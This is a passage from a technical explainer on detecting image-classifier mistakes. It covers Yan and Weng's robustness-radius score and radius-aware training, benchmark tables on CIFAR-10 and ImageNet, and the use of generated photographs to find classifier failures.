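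Finding the exact radius is impractical for a deep network, so Yan and Weng estimate it. One method searches along the FGSM direction for the smallest step that changes the answer, which takes 25 passes through the network. A faster method assumes that the logits change linearly. For each rival class, it divides the predicted class's lead by the rate at which that lead shrinks, then keeps the smallest result. A lead of 2 that shrinks at a rate of 500 would give a radius of 0.004, about one 8-bit step. The faster method processed 825 images per second, compared with 60 for the search and 952 for softmax confidence. Its AUROC was almost as high as the search's.

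Yan and Weng also retrain the classifier to make the radius more informative. Their radius-aware training (RAT) adds a second term to the usual loss J:

- if the answer is right, the largest J(x′, y) over all images x′ within ε of x;
- if the answer is wrong, the smallest J(x′, y) over the same images.

The first case pushes the boundary away from correctly classified images. The second reduces the penalty for misclassified images that a small change would correct, which lets those images stay near the boundary. Yan and Weng set ε to 0.001, about a quarter of an 8-bit step.

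The table compares RAT with other methods. For FPR95, mistakes are the positives.

| Method | CIFAR-10 AUROC | CIFAR-10 FPR95 | CIFAR-10 AURC | ImageNet AUROC | ImageNet FPR95 | ImageNet AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 92.4% | 38.2% | 5.09 | 86.4% | 46.0% | 69.7 |
| ODIN | 92.6% | 54.1% | 4.87 | 86.4% | 46.0% | 69.7 |
| OpenMix | 92.1% | 28.8% | 5.96 | 86.7% | 45.4% | 65.5 |
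| RAT, radius as score | 94.8% | 16.6% | 3.60 | 84.7% | 53.1% | 71.9 |
| RAT, softmax confidence as score | 94.1% | 19.9% | 3.77 | 86.8% | 47.4% | 65.0 |

Yan and Weng report reductions of up to 29.3% in AURC and 21.62% in FPR95. These figures match the CIFAR-10 results, where AURC fell from 5.09 to 3.60 and FPR95 fell by 21.6 percentage points compared with softmax confidence. On ImageNet, the radius did worse than softmax confidence on all three measures. Using softmax confidence with the RAT classifier lowered the ImageNet AURC, but part of that reduction came from the classifier's higher accuracy (77.3% instead of 76.2%).

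Much of the gain on CIFAR-10 may come from adversarial training in general. With another network and the radius as the score, AUROC was 92.6% after standard training, 95.5% after ordinary adversarial training and 95.9% after RAT. The difference between the last two is smaller than the variation between runs. RAT's special treatment of wrong answers may have had little effect because a modern network misclassifies few of its training images. Yan and Weng also trained with Mixup, which blends pairs of training images and their labels. On the same network, Mixup alone raised the AUROC of softmax confidence from 89.8% to 93.4%.

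On CIFAR-10, the radius also lost less of its accuracy than other scores when Yan and Weng looked only at confident answers, and RAT with the radius beat the baselines on all 15 kinds of corruption. However, RAT requires retraining the classifier. Developers who must keep the classifier frozen can use the radius alone, but on the standard CIFAR-10 network this lowered AURC only from 4.43 to 4.08, while ODIN reached 3.48.

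### Other sources of training mistakes

OpenMix, the best-performing rival in some of Yan and Weng's tests, adds a "reject" class to the classifier and retrains it on blends of ordinary training images and unrelated ones. The more of the unrelated image a blend contains, the more probability the classifier should give to "reject". This trains the classifier to be less certain about images that fall between familiar and unfamiliar ones. OpenMix needed 300,000 extra images for each CIFAR collection and 1.8 million for ImageNet. On CIFAR-100, its AURC was lower than RAT's with one network (34.4 against 39.1) and higher with another (71.8 against 67.7).

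Image generators can help find classifier mistakes that look more like natural ones than those caused by small adversarial perturbations. In *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning*, Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal (2022) generated photorealistic images of a chosen object and kept those that a classifier got wrong. A second model captioned these images, and the generator made more images from the captions. The method needs only the classifier's predictions, not its weights or gradients.

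One description added a flower to pictures of flies, which raised a ResNet-50's rate of serious mistakes from 0.48% to 4.11% and made it predict "bee" 497 times as often. A one-step perturbation cannot add this kind of misleading background. The effect also appeared in real photographs, though the sample was small. The classifier labeled two of 30 pictures of flies on flowers as bees, compared with none of 30 pictures from a web search for flies.

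Wiles and colleagues collected 12,332 failures of a ResNet-50 and 9,536 of a vision transformer. A second ResNet-50, trained from a different random start, also failed on 78% of the first one's failures. A detector could learn from collections of this size, but Wiles and colleagues used theirs only to study the classifiers.

Finding rare mistakes this way can require a very large number of images. Wiles and colleagues generated 9.1 million images to collect 20 pictures of Persian cats that the ResNet-50 classified as snow leopards. The generated pictures were also easier to classify than real ones. The ResNet-50 made serious mistakes on 0.11% of the generated Persian cats, compared with 16% of those in the ImageNet test set.

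Some pictures are also mislabeled, because the generator drew the wrong object for 1.45% of unambiguous descriptions. That is more than the classifier's rate of serious mistakes on ordinary generated cats, flies or crayfish, so some apparent failures may be correct answers to wrongly drawn pictures. Someone would have to check the pictures before training a detector on them, or the detector would learn to flag correct answers.

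The table compares these sources with small attacks.

| Source | Realism | Quantity | Main cost | Needs gradients? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small attacks | normal-looking pictures, artificial cause | several per labelled image | computing the attacks | yes |
| Held-out natural mistakes | real | limited by the classifier's error rate | labelled images kept from the classifier | no |
| Blends with unrelated images | low | almost unlimited | extra images and retraining | yes, to retrain the classifier |
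| Generated photographs | fairly high, with some wrong labels | thousands | generating and checking many pictures | no |

At ImageNet's error rates, a few thousand held-out images supply enough natural mistakes to train a small detector. Attacks are more attractive when the classifier is very accurate and few labelled images can be spared, provided that the developers have its weights. If they can only query the classifier, held-out mistakes and generated photographs are the practical sources. Generated photographs are especially useful when the developers suspect a particular weakness, such as relying on misleading backgrounds, and can describe it in words.
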